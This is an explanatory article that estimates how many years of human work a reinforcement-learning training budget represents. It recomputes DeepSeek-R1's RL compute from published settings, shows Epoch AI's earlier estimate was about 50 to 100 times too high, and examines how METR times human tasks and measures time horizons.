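# Converting AI training compute into years of human work, and comparing reinforcement learning with pretraining budgets

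## Training compute, reinforcement learning and human task-time

The first stage of training a large language model is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of web pages, books and code. A later stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks such as maths problems or software repairs, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the model according to the scores. Both stages use computation, which is measured in the same unit. If an RL run used as much computation as pretraining, how much human work would its tasks represent?

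In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) estimated that matching a leading model's pretraining budget with RL would involve tasks that would take people about 10,000 years to do. They scaled this up from their estimate of about six years for the RL stage of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025.

This estimate is useful to forecasters because someone has to make the RL tasks. The text for pretraining already existed, but RL needs problems whose answers can be scored reliably, and those are much scarcer. Barnett and colleagues compare this to having to write an entire pretraining corpus before training a model on it. They also argue that computation makes up most of the cost of training, so raising RL to the level of pretraining would improve models a good deal without adding much to the total cost. If they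 are right, the supply of tasks is what limits RL, and a total in human years roughly indicates the size of the shortfall. They published the estimate through Mechanize, a company that builds RL tasks, so they have a commercial interest in a large estimate.

Other people in the industry describe the same shortage, though. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and the start-ups that supply them, and they call creating tasks a key bottleneck. Their interviewees said a single task usually costs $200 to $2,000.

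AI companies are also already using large amounts of compute for RL. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) cites an estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis of how Anthropic and OpenAI divide their combined compute. In that estimate, pretraining falls from 67% of the total in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while RL and other post-training rise from 5% to 55%. These shares cover everything the two companies run, so the split within any one model's training may be quite different.

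### Counting pretraining compute

The unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. A run's training compute is the total number of FLOP in it. (Chip makers use a similar-looking abbreviation for operations per second, which is a speed. Here FLOP is always an amount.)

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In one early dataset of web pages, 16.2 billion words became 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word. That dataset comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, who also set out the standard rule for pretraining compute:

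C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers, or weights) and D is the number of tokens in the training text.

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training performs for each token. In the forward pass, the model predicts the next token by multiplying each parameter by some input and adding the product to a running sum, which is two operations per parameter. In the backward pass, the training program works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change to make the correct token more likely. This takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, or about four more per parameter.

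The rule leaves out the compute used for attention, which relates each token to the tokens before it. Kaplan and colleagues could ignore it because they trained on passages of only 1,024 tokens. Attention takes more compute as the text gets longer, and in RL a model may write tens of thousands of tokens on one problem, so the omission matters more in RL than in pretraining.

DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek built R1, makes a good worked example because the company published the inputs. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that it sends each token through only a small part of the network. Just 37 billion parameters do any work on a given token. These are the active parameters, and they are the ones that belong in the formula:

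6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Putting in all 671 billion by mistake would give an answer 18 times too large.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, did the same multiplication, rounded the result to 3 × 10²⁴, and compared it with the chip time DeepSeek reported, about 2.66 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips. The FLOP total implies that the chips ran at about 23% of their peak arithmetic speed. Epoch AI thought this was, if anything, rather low, and attributed it to the difficulty of moving data between chips in a model of this type. The chip-hours also come from DeepSeek, so the comparison shows only that the company's figures are consistent with each other. The frontier budget in the 10,000-year estimate is 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 180 times as much as DeepSeek's run.

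### One step of reinforcement learning

During pretraining, the text supplies the right answer at every token. In RL, the model writes its own text, and the training program gets a score only after the attempt is over. The program then has to turn that score into changes to billions of parameters. DeepSeek did this with a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO).

In reinforcement learning, a training program might give a model the same maths problem, one with a known numerical answer, 16 times. The model picks each token partly at random, so the 16 solutions differ. A checking program compares each final answer with the reference answer and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Each complete attempt is called a rollout, and the number of rollouts per problem is the group size. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a group size of 16 and a limit of 32,768 tokens per rollout. DeepSeek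 doubled that token limit late in one of its runs.

Suppose 4 of the 16 are right. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation, a measure of how far the scores spread around the average, is 0.43. The program subtracts the average from each score and divides by the standard deviation:

- each correct attempt gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.73
- each wrong attempt gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about −0.58

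Researchers call this number the advantage. The program changes the weights so that the model becomes more likely to produce the four correct attempts and less likely to produce the other twelve, in proportion to the advantages. Every token in an attempt shares that attempt's advantage, so a sensible line in a failed solution becomes less likely along with the mistake. Two further terms in the formula keep the update small. One caps how much a single update can gain by changing the probability of a piece of text, and the other penalises large departures from an earlier copy of the model.

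When attempts are scored 0 or 1 and a share p of them succeeds, each success gets an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and each failure gets −√(p/(1 − p)). A lone success among 16 attempts gets +3.87, but when 15 of the 16 succeed, each success gets only +0.26. A rare success on a hard problem therefore affects the weights much more than a routine success on an easy one.

An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to estimate the expected score. GRPO uses the group average instead, so it doesn't need a second network. However, the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that developers often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than other methods need, because an answer's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the other answers to the same prompt.

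Some of those samples are wasted. If all 16 attempts succeed, or all 16 fail, every score equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from them. In the experiments in *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025), the training program set such groups aside and updated the weights only after collecting a full batch of useful attempts. Developers also try to choose problems of suitable difficulty. Several people who spoke to Barber and Denain wanted the model to succeed at least 2 or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 rollouts. Larger groups help with hard problems. If the model solves a problem 2% of the time, a group of 16 has about a 28% chance of containing at least one success, and a group of 64 has about a 73% chance, but the larger group takes four times as much compute.

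A real training step handles many problems at once. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first model in the R1 project, with RL alone. Each step covered 32 questions with 16 attempts each, or 512 rollouts, and the run's 10,400 steps produced about 5.3 million rollouts. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the run lasted 1.6 epochs, or passes through the whole set of questions, so the model attempted each question about 26 times on average (16 × 1.6).

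The loop is the same outside mathematics, but a rollout can be much longer. The model may have to repair a program, for example, editing files and running commands many times before a set of tests grades the result. Lambert shows figures from one day of a Microsoft AI training run in which the median rollout took 7 minutes for maths and science problems and 93 minutes for software engineering. Some people in the industry say "environment" where others say "task". Below, a "task" is one problem together with a way of scoring answers to it.

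### Task-time

Task-time is the total time people would need to do each distinct task in the run once. If there are M tasks and a person would need h hours for a typical one, the task-time is M × h hours. Barnett and colleagues call this "model-facing task-time".

How often the model attempts a task makes no difference to this total. Suppose a person would need five minutes for the maths problem above. The problem adds five minutes to the task-time, even though the model attempted it 16 times, and it still adds five minutes if the program brings it back for a second epoch and the model attempts it 16 times more. The compute, meanwhile, includes every one of the 32 attempts:

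RL compute ≈ M × epochs × group size × tokens per rollout × FLOP per token

Counting each task once makes sense if the concern is the supply of tasks, since a company has to obtain a task only once to train a model on it repeatedly. Counting every attempt is a better way to compare how much practice a model and a human student get, and for DeepSeek-R1-Zero it gives a total about 26 times larger.

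Task-time also differs from the time it takes to build a task. Someone can copy a five-minute problem from an old exam in seconds, but a five-minute office task in a realistic replica of a company's software could take days to set up. Ten thousand years of task-time might therefore take far more or far less than ten thousand years of labour to produce.

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, give an example in dollars of how far compute and task-time can diverge. They imagine a task on which each rollout takes 500,000 tokens, at $15 per million tokens, with a group size of 64. Presenting the task once costs $480. They assume that a developer reuses the task five times across its research and production runs, for a total of $2,400 and 320 attempts at one problem. They took the group size of 64 from DeepSeek-R1, but that model's developers report 16, which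 would reduce the total to $600 without changing the task-time.

To convert a compute budget into years of human work, a forecaster first divides the compute of a known RL run by its task-time, which gives an exchange rate in FLOP per human-year. Dividing the new budget by that rate gives the number of years. Checking the 10,000-year figure therefore requires knowing how much compute DeepSeek-R1's RL stage used, how many distinct tasks went into it, and how long a person would need for each. The time per task is the least certain of these, because Barnett and colleagues simply assume five minutes per problem.

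Applying the exchange rate to future runs also means assuming that they will treat their tasks roughly as DeepSeek did. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge this assumption for group sizes and epochs, on which they had little data. If developers moved from 16 attempts per task to 64 and changed nothing else, the same budget would cover a quarter as many human years. Longer rollouts and larger models would also reduce the number of human years covered, unless the tasks took people longer too.

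The estimate uses years of about 8,766 hours, which include nights and weekends. Its 10,000 years equal nearly 44,000 working years of about 2,000 hours each.

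## Counting the compute in a reinforcement learning run

An error in the compute estimate for the known RL run throws off the number of human years by the same factor. If the run used a fiftieth of the compute that the forecaster assumed, the same budget covers fifty times as many tasks. Epoch AI made the best-known estimate for DeepSeek's run in January 2025, and figures that DeepSeek published later show that this estimate was 50 to 100 times too high.

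Splitting FLOP per token into two factors turns the earlier formula into a product of six numbers:

RL compute = tasks × epochs × group size × tokens per rollout × active parameters × FLOP per parameter per token

The first three give the number of rollouts. Developers often publish the number of training steps and the number of questions per step instead of tasks and epochs. Either pair works, because steps × questions per step and tasks × epochs both count how many times the training program presents a question. We can therefore calculate a run's compute without knowing how many distinct tasks it used. The number of distinct tasks matters only for the human side of the conversion.

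Strictly, the tokens in a rollout include the question as well as the answer. Counting the question makes little difference for DeepSeek, since its maths questions averaged 122 tokens and the answers ran to thousands of tokens. It could matter more in software tasks, where the model has to read files and error messages.

### Operations per token

In RL the usual figure is about 8 operations per parameter per token, against 6 in pretraining, because the model has to write the text before it can learn from it:

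- generating the token takes 2 operations per parameter (one forward pass)
- running the finished text through the model again, at the start of the update, takes another 2
- the backward pass takes 4

The second forward pass is needed because the backward pass uses intermediate results that text-generation software doesn't normally keep. DeepSeek generated its rollouts with one program and updated the weights with another, so its model had to process every rollout at least twice.

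Many runs need more than 8. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses 8 for the basic method and 10 when the training program also runs the reference model, an earlier copy of the model being trained. The reference model is the same size and makes one forward pass over every rollout, which adds 2.

The update compares the model's current probability for each token with the probability it gave that token when it wrote the rollout. Some training programs recalculate the earlier probabilities in a separate pass, which adds another 2. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026) includes this pass but no reference model, and arrives at 10. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that a run with both needs 12. PPO needs more compute still because it has a second network, for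 which *Neural Thickets* (2026) adds 2 for the forward pass and 4 for the backward pass.

For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 10 is a better figure than 8 because its training used a reference model, which DeepSeek replaced with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. DeepSeek also made 16 updates from each batch of 8,192 rollouts, so the model had already changed by the second update. The updates therefore required the original probabilities, which DeepSeek could either save during generation or recalculate. Recalculating them would make the figure 12. The calculations below use 8, as Epoch AI did, unless they state otherwise. Using 12 instead would raise a total by half, which is small compared with the error in Epoch AI's estimate.

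The factor of 8 leaves out attention, which takes a larger share of the compute as rollouts get longer. DeepSeek-V3 uses an unusual form of attention that saves memory but requires more arithmetic. Epoch AI calculates that its attention takes as many operations as its parameters do once the text reaches about 5,000 tokens, compared with about 50,000 for Meta's Llama 3 70B.

If attention doubles the compute needed for a token at position 5,000, generating a rollout of L tokens takes an average of about 2 × (1 + L/10,000) operations per parameter per token. That is 2.8 for a rollout of 4,000 tokens, 3.6 for 8,000, and 8.6 for 32,768, DeepSeek's initial limit. The update avoids most of this extra compute because the training program already has the whole text and can calculate attention more efficiently.

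Grading takes almost no compute when a program compares a number with the right answer. If a second model does the grading, it has to read the rollout, which takes 2 operations per token for each of its own parameters. A grader ten times the size of the model in training would add 20 operations per token for each parameter of the model in training, more than everything else combined. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had only rule-based graders. For the final R1 model, DeepSeek used reward models (networks trained to score answers), but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its second RL stage.

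**Discarded rollouts.** Some training programs discard groups of rollouts that all got the same score. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) describes doing this to speed up training. A discarded rollout takes 2 operations per parameter per token instead of 8. If the program discards half of all rollouts, the total per token kept rises from 8 to 10 operations per parameter. If it discards nine in ten, the total is 26.

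*sGPO* (2026) exploits this difference in compute. Before training starts, the model makes eight attempts at every question without being updated. This takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token and is meant to reduce the number of training tokens, which take 10 to 12. Anyone estimating compute from outside needs to know whether a developer's published number of rollouts includes the ones it discarded. DeepSeek's number does not seem to leave any out, since each batch of 8,192 rollouts divides exactly into 16 updates of 512.

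A run with fewer rollouts can still use more compute. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* compares GRPO with evolution strategies, which randomly change the weights and test each altered model, without a backward pass. The evolution runs produced 90,000 rollouts each and the GRPO run produced 19,200, but GRPO used 1.2 to 1.3 times as much compute because each of its tokens required five times as many operations and its rollouts were longer.

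### Epoch AI's estimate

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, some people suspected the company of hiding the model's training cost. Epoch AI tried to estimate the cost of the RL stage from what DeepSeek had disclosed. At the time, the R1 paper did not give the number of questions per step or the group size, so Epoch AI had to find substitutes for those figures.

The estimate used about 8,000 steps and an average response length of about 4,000 tokens, both read from the paper's charts. The number of questions per step and rollouts per question were missing, so it used the values from an earlier DeepSeek project, which were 1,024 and 64. Its factor of 8 matches that of Shen and colleagues but is made up differently, with 4 for generation, including attention, and 4 for the backward pass. It counted only one forward pass, and the compute this leaves out equals the extra compute it included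 for attention.

8,000 × 1,024 × 64 × 4,000 × 37 billion × 8 ≈ 6.2 × 10²³ FLOP

Epoch AI's published figure of 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP is only trivially different. Either figure puts the RL stage at roughly 20% of the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that Epoch AI calculated for pretraining.

Epoch AI called the batch size and group size the biggest source of uncertainty in its calculation. It said DeepSeek could quite plausibly have used 512 questions instead of 1,024, which would halve the result, but the actual number turned out to be 32.

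It also tested the estimate against the calendar. The model generates the tokens of a rollout one after another, so 8,000 steps of 4,000 tokens meant 32 million tokens in sequence. At the 50 tokens per second at which DeepSeek was serving R1 to customers, this would take seven or eight days, which seemed reasonable. DeepSeek later reported 198 hours, or just over eight days. But this test could never have caught the error, because the number of rollouts running side by side doesn't enter into it. (The close match is also partly luck, since DeepSeek generated its rollouts in about 650 large rounds rather than 8,000 small ones.)

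### The count with DeepSeek's own figures

*DeepSeek-R1* now gives settings that imply about 5.3 million rollouts, about 98 times fewer than the 524 million implied by Epoch AI's inputs. The real run had 1.3 times as many steps as Epoch AI assumed, but 32 times fewer questions per step and 4 times fewer rollouts per question.

The response length is less certain because DeepSeek shows it only in a chart. From that chart, Epoch AI estimates that responses averaged about 4,000 tokens over roughly the first 8,000 steps and reached about 8,000 tokens by the end of that period. At step 8,200 DeepSeek raised the limit on each rollout from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and it reports that responses then became significantly longer. If responses averaged 4,000 tokens before the change and 16,000 over the last 2,200 steps, which are about a fifth of the run, the average for the whole run would be about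 6,500. For the overall average to reach 8,000, responses in those last steps would have to average about 23,000 tokens.

DeepSeek's other data point to a similar length. For a later stage, the company collected about 600,000 worked solutions to reasoning problems, most of them from a related model that had been trained with RL. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) lists their average lengths as 6,094 tokens for maths and 7,436 for code. These averages are only a rough guide to the length of R1-Zero's training rollouts, because the solutions are not from that training run and DeepSeek kept only the correct, readable ones. Both averages fall between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens.

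| | January 2025 estimate | Published settings |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 8,000 | 10,400 |
| Questions per step | 1,024 | 32 |
| Rollouts per question | 64 | 16 |
| Total rollouts | 524 million | 5.3 million |
| Tokens per rollout | 4,000 | 4,000 to 8,000 |
| Total tokens | 2.1 trillion | 21 to 43 billion |
| RL compute, at 8 FLOP per parameter per token | 6.2 × 10²³ | 0.6 to 1.3 × 10²² |

So the RL run used about 10²² FLOP, 49 to 98 times less than Epoch AI estimated. With 12 operations per parameter per token instead of 8, the upper end of the range would be 1.9 × 10²² FLOP.

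Uncertainty about rollout length is not enough to justify the original estimate. Even if every rollout had run to the token limit, which is impossible given the chart, the average would be about 39,700 tokens and the total about 6.3 × 10²² FLOP, excluding the extra compute for attention. That total is only a tenth of the original estimate.

Epoch AI took its figure of 1,024 questions from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), DeepSeek's earlier project, which reports 64 outputs for each question and a "training batch size" of 1024. Epoch AI read the batch size as a number of questions. The R1 paper, however, uses the same phrase for a number of rollouts, where 32 questions with 16 rollouts each make "a training batch size of 512". If the phrase had the same meaning in *DeepSeekMath*, a step there covered only 16 questions, and Epoch AI multiplied by the group size twice. Dividing its answer by 64 gives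 9.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, almost exactly what the published settings give. This is an inference, because DeepSeek has not said what the phrase meant in 2024, but it would explain nearly the whole gap.

### The hardware ceiling

The published running time provides a separate check that doesn't depend on batch sizes or response lengths. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours, or 101,000 GPU-hours. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the kind of chip on which most developers train models, and a GPU-hour is one of them in use for one hour.) Epoch AI gives the H800's peak speed in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic as 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. If every chip had worked at that speed without a moment's pause, the run would have performed

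101,000 × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP

Epoch AI's estimate of 6.1 × 10²³ is 1.7 times this maximum. The chips can also calculate in a less precise 8-bit format, which DeepSeek used for much of its pretraining. This at most doubles the speed, which raises the maximum to 7.2 × 10²³. To reach Epoch AI's estimate, DeepSeek would have had to run all its calculations in 8-bit and keep the chips at 85% of peak speed throughout, and no RL run comes near that.

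Dividing the corrected count by the 16-bit ceiling gives the utilisation, the share of the chips' peak speed that the run achieved:

10²² / 3.6 × 10²³ ≈ 3%

The range is about 2% to 6%, depending on the length of the rollouts and on whether the count includes attention, the reference model and recalculated probabilities. By the same 16-bit measure, DeepSeek-V3's pretraining reached about 35%. (The 23% that Epoch AI calculated for it is a share of the higher 8-bit peak.)

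In January 2025, Epoch AI reasoned that RL would cost as much as pretraining only if the chips ran about five times less efficiently, at around 5% of peak, and dismissed such low figures as unrealistic. R1-Zero's utilisation was about 2% by the same measure.

The two mistakes partly offset each other in dollars. Epoch AI counted far too many operations but assumed the chips would perform them far too quickly, so it estimated that training R1 from V3 cost about $1 million. DeepSeek later reported $294,000, assuming a rent of $2 per GPU-hour, so the dollar estimate was too high by a factor of about 3.4 rather than 50 or more. According to CTV News, this was the first estimate of R1's training cost that DeepSeek had released. The $294,000 excludes the pretraining of V3, which cost about $5.3 million at the same rent.

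The January article has no correction, but Epoch AI assumes utilisation of 5% to 20% for RL and 15% to 35% for pretraining in its later work on AI companies' spending. R1-Zero's utilisation would be at or below the bottom of the RL range.

### Why generating text uses chips poorly

Pretraining text already exists, so a chip can process thousands of tokens at once. During generation, the model must produce tokens in order because each depends on those before it. For every new token, the chip must fetch the model's weights from memory, and fetching a weight takes much longer than the multiplication and addition that follow. Generating many texts at once helps because the chip can use each fetched weight for all of them.

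That remedy was limited in DeepSeek's run because its 8,192 rollouts, spread over 512 GPUs, came to only 16 per GPU at the start of each round, and fewer as the shorter ones finished. V3's design limited it further. Each layer consists largely of 256 separate blocks, called experts, and each token goes to only 8 of them, so each expert processes about one token in 32. If a group of chips is generating 320 texts at once, each expert processes about ten tokens at each step, and the chips still have to read its weights from memory for those ten.

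Chips also lose time waiting, which Patel and AJ (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, link to rollouts finishing at different times, work that is hard to divide evenly between chips, and the need to send new weights to every chip after an update. The gap between the first and last rollouts to finish can be very large. At 50 tokens per second, a rollout of 6,000 tokens takes two minutes and one of 32,768 takes eleven, while DeepSeek's average round, including the updates, lasted about 18 minutes. If one rollout in every round had run to the limit at that speed, generation alone would have taken about 143 of the run's 198 hours, with most of the chips idle for much of that time.

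DeepSeek's engineers knew about the problem and had the model guess several tokens ahead and then check the guesses, mainly to shorten the longest rollouts. They also ran the graders while other work was going on. But they moved each model out of the chips' memory when its part of the round was over and then loaded the next one, so generation and training alternated on the same hardware.

Generation accounts for a small part of the arithmetic but can take most of the time. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) describes a GRPO run in which generation used 0.349 × 10¹⁸ of 1.421 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or about a quarter, as the ratio of 2 to 8 would suggest. If DeepSeek's updates ran at 35% of peak, like its pretraining, then for the whole run to average 3%, the generation stages, including all the waiting, must have averaged about 0.8% and taken more than nine-tenths of the hours. DeepSeek has not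 published the actual split, and its updates probably ran below 35%, but generation would take most of the time under any plausible assumption.

R1-Zero isn't the only RL run with low chip utilization. Shen and colleagues trained small models to solve chess puzzles, and report that 2,000 RL steps on a 50-million-parameter model took about 160 GPU-hours on Nvidia H200s. Each step used 256 puzzles, with 8 rollouts per puzzle of at most 3,072 tokens each. Even if every rollout had reached that length, the chips would have averaged only about 1% of their peak. Very small models are hard to run efficiently whatever the training method, so this is weaker evidence than DeepSeek's run about what large developers achieve.

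### Operations or GPU-hours

RL's share of DeepSeek's training compute depends a great deal on the unit.

| Measure | Pretraining | RL | RL relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP, January 2025 estimate | 3 × 10²⁴ | 6.1 × 10²³ | 20% |
| FLOP, published settings (R1-Zero) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | about 10²² | 0.3% |
| GPU-hours (R1-Zero) | 2.66 million | 101,000 | 3.8% |
| GPU-hours (all of R1) | 2.66 million | 147,000 | 5.5% |

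The last row adds 41,000 GPU-hours for training R1 and 5,000 for preparing worked examples, so the fair figure to compare with 0.3% is 3.8%. One H800 performed about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per hour in pretraining and about 10¹⁷ per hour in RL, roughly a twelfth as many.

Shen and colleagues prefer to count FLOP when they study how to divide compute between the two stages. They argue that running time depends partly on how each stage is engineered, which can differ a lot, although it better measures what a run really costs. Outsiders can also calculate FLOP from published settings. GPU-hours, which developers pay for, depend on the type of chip and the quality of the software. Neither unit covers the CPUs that, according to Patel and AJ, run most of the simulated software and websites in RL tasks.

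The choice between FLOP and GPU-hours matters for any forecast in which RL matches pretraining. To match V3's pretraining in FLOP, DeepSeek would have had to run about 330 times as much RL as it did for R1-Zero. At the same efficiency, this would take 33 million GPU-hours, or about $66 million at $2 an hour, compared with $5.3 million for pretraining. Matching pretraining in GPU-hours would take only about 26 times as much RL, which would use 8% of pretraining's FLOP. Matching GPU-hours therefore requires about a twelfth as many rollouts as matching FLOP, and about a twelfth as many tasks if the developer reuses each task equally often. Better software would narrow this difference. In the middle of the ranges that Epoch AI now assumes, pretraining uses chips about twice as efficiently as RL, rather than the roughly twelve times implied by DeepSeek's figures.

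## Assigning human time to tasks and text

Researchers can estimate how long a task takes a human by timing people doing it, asking an expert, or assuming a round number. Barnett and colleagues assumed five minutes for each of the 600,000 maths problems they attribute to DeepSeek-R1. Timing people is more reliable but expensive. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has timed people on a large set of software tasks, and its records show how much the measured time depends on who does the task and how researchers average the results.

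### How METR times people

The method comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). METR hires contractors who work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They average about five years of experience, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They work in the same computer environment as the AI models and earn bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other contractors. METR records their screens to prevent cheating. One task, looking up a fact on Wikipedia, takes about a minute. Another, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes about eight hours.

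METR discards failed human attempts. Excluding a set of tasks that take only seconds, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded, so almost half the data is removed. Kwa and colleagues argue that people often fail for reasons that don't apply to a model, such as boredom or lack of expertise. METR's pay scheme also encouraged contractors to give up early on a hard task and start another.

The drawback is that hard tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose four people try a task, and two finish in three hours each while the other two give up after five. METR would record a length of three hours, although the four people worked for 16 hours in total and produced two solutions. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that accounting for failed attempts raises the measured abilities of AI models by 28% to 47%.

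METR takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which is the nth root of the product of n times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. The geometric mean gives less weight to very slow attempts, and Kwa and colleagues found that it predicts the success of AI models better.

The geometric mean is less suitable for task-time, which is a sum of hours. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. With the spread in that analysis, the ordinary average is about 36% higher than the geometric mean. Because METR's lengths are geometric means, a task-time total built from them would be about a quarter too low, even if every length were otherwise correct.

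Random differences between people mostly cancel out over thousands of tasks, so they matter less than a consistent difference. ErnestScribbler calculates that if all of METR's times were off in the same direction by the typical spread between people, the results for AI models would change by a factor of 2.3.

### Time horizons

METR uses these lengths to calculate a model's 50% time horizon, which is the human length of the tasks that the model completes about half the time. It fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

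p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If a model has a two-hour horizon and β is 1, the curve predicts success on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. The horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, and the model may spend much less time on them than a person would.

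In early 2025 the best models had time horizons of about an hour. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set to 228 tasks, including 31 that take people eight hours or more. METR had human times for only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon in that release, 320 minutes, with a confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

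METR then built harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities models need for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tasks would take people far longer than the earlier ones, and some abilities are still improving exponentially. Models did worse on open-ended work that calls for judgement. For example, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Tasks that take a person an hour can therefore differ greatly in difficulty for a model, depending on the kind of work.

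A large total task-time can come entirely from short tasks. METR explains that 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each take one. In a single 1,000-hour task, later steps depend on the results of earlier ones. A model trained on ten thousand years of five-minute problems would get plenty of practice at such problems, but it might learn little about managing a project that takes months.

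### Estimates and assumptions

Timing people becomes impractical as tasks get longer. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. An RL run may include hundreds of thousands of tasks, so a forecaster will almost always have to estimate how long the tasks take.

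Expert estimates of how long a task takes are not much less accurate than timing one person doing it. METR found that 80% of its estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, compared with a factor of about three for one person's attempt. But estimates can also be consistently too high or too low, particularly for short tasks.

Kwa and colleagues compared estimated and measured times for problems in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems. Annotators had sorted the problems by how long they thought an engineer would need after spending a few hours getting to know the code. METR timed contractors on four problems from the "under 15 minutes" group, and they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The geometric mean is 33 minutes, about eight times the 3.9 minutes that Kwa and colleagues had assigned to problems in that group. Two problems in the one-to-four-hour group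 took between two and three hours, as expected. Six problems are too few to establish a general rule, but METR's recordings suggest one reason for the difference. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three-quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

Barnett and colleagues give no timing data to support their figure of five minutes per problem. Time limits in school math competitions suggest a rough plausible range. The American AMC 12 exam allows 75 minutes for 25 problems, or three minutes each, and the harder AIME allows three hours for 15 problems, or 12 minutes each. At three minutes per problem, 600,000 problems would take 3.4 continuous years, and at 12 minutes, 13.7 years. An average adult would need longer, since these limits are set for strong students, many of whom don't finish.

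Forecasters can't easily check the assumption against model performance. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared human times with the difficulty of METR's tasks for 26 AI models. Difficulty barely changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rose steadily with human time. If the same holds for maths problems, a model's success rate would be little help in telling whether a problem takes a person 3 minutes or 20.

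### Experts and newcomers

The same task can also have two correct lengths, depending on how well the person doing it knows the code. Kwa and colleagues took several recent problems from one of METR's own code repositories and compared how long they took the code's maintainers and skilled contractors who had never seen it. On the four problems with times for both groups, the maintainers took 5, 20, 5 and 5 minutes. The contractors took 81, 113, 69 and 93 minutes, and the 113-minute solution still needed changes. In total, the maintainers took 35 minutes and the contractors almost six hours, about ten times as long.

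The maintainers already knew the tools, how the program was organised, and where similar bugs had occurred. The contractors had to learn all this before making a change that was often small. For one problem, a maintainer added simple comments to ten files in less than five minutes. The same task took a contractor an hour and a half, and the AI models failed it in all of about 30 attempts.

Newcomers' times were a better guide to the models' performance than experts' times, which makes sense because a model also starts without experience of the codebase. METR therefore describes its two-hour tasks as what a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours. For RL tasks, the newcomer's time is probably the better choice for describing how difficult the tasks are. The expert's time is more appropriate for comparing the total with the labour in a real software project, because experienced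 staff do much of that work. Self-contained maths problems have no codebase to learn, although a professional mathematician would still be much faster than most people.

### Continuous years and working years

Once each task has a length, the total in years depends on how many hours a year contains:

600,000 × 5 minutes = 3,000,000 minutes = 50,000 hours

The 50,000 hours equal 5.7 continuous years (8,766 hours each), which Barnett and colleagues round to six, or 25 working years (2,000 hours each). Kwa and colleagues use working time in their forecasts, counting a month as 167 hours, because people can't work around the clock.

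Forecasters can use either unit if they use it throughout. But Barnett and colleagues compare their 10,000 years of RL tasks with the work that went into *Grand Theft Auto V* and Windows Server 2008, which they also put at around 10,000 years each. Estimates of labour on software projects normally count working years. If these estimates do, the comparison mixes units, and the RL tasks would represent more than four times as much work as either project.

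### Human time for text

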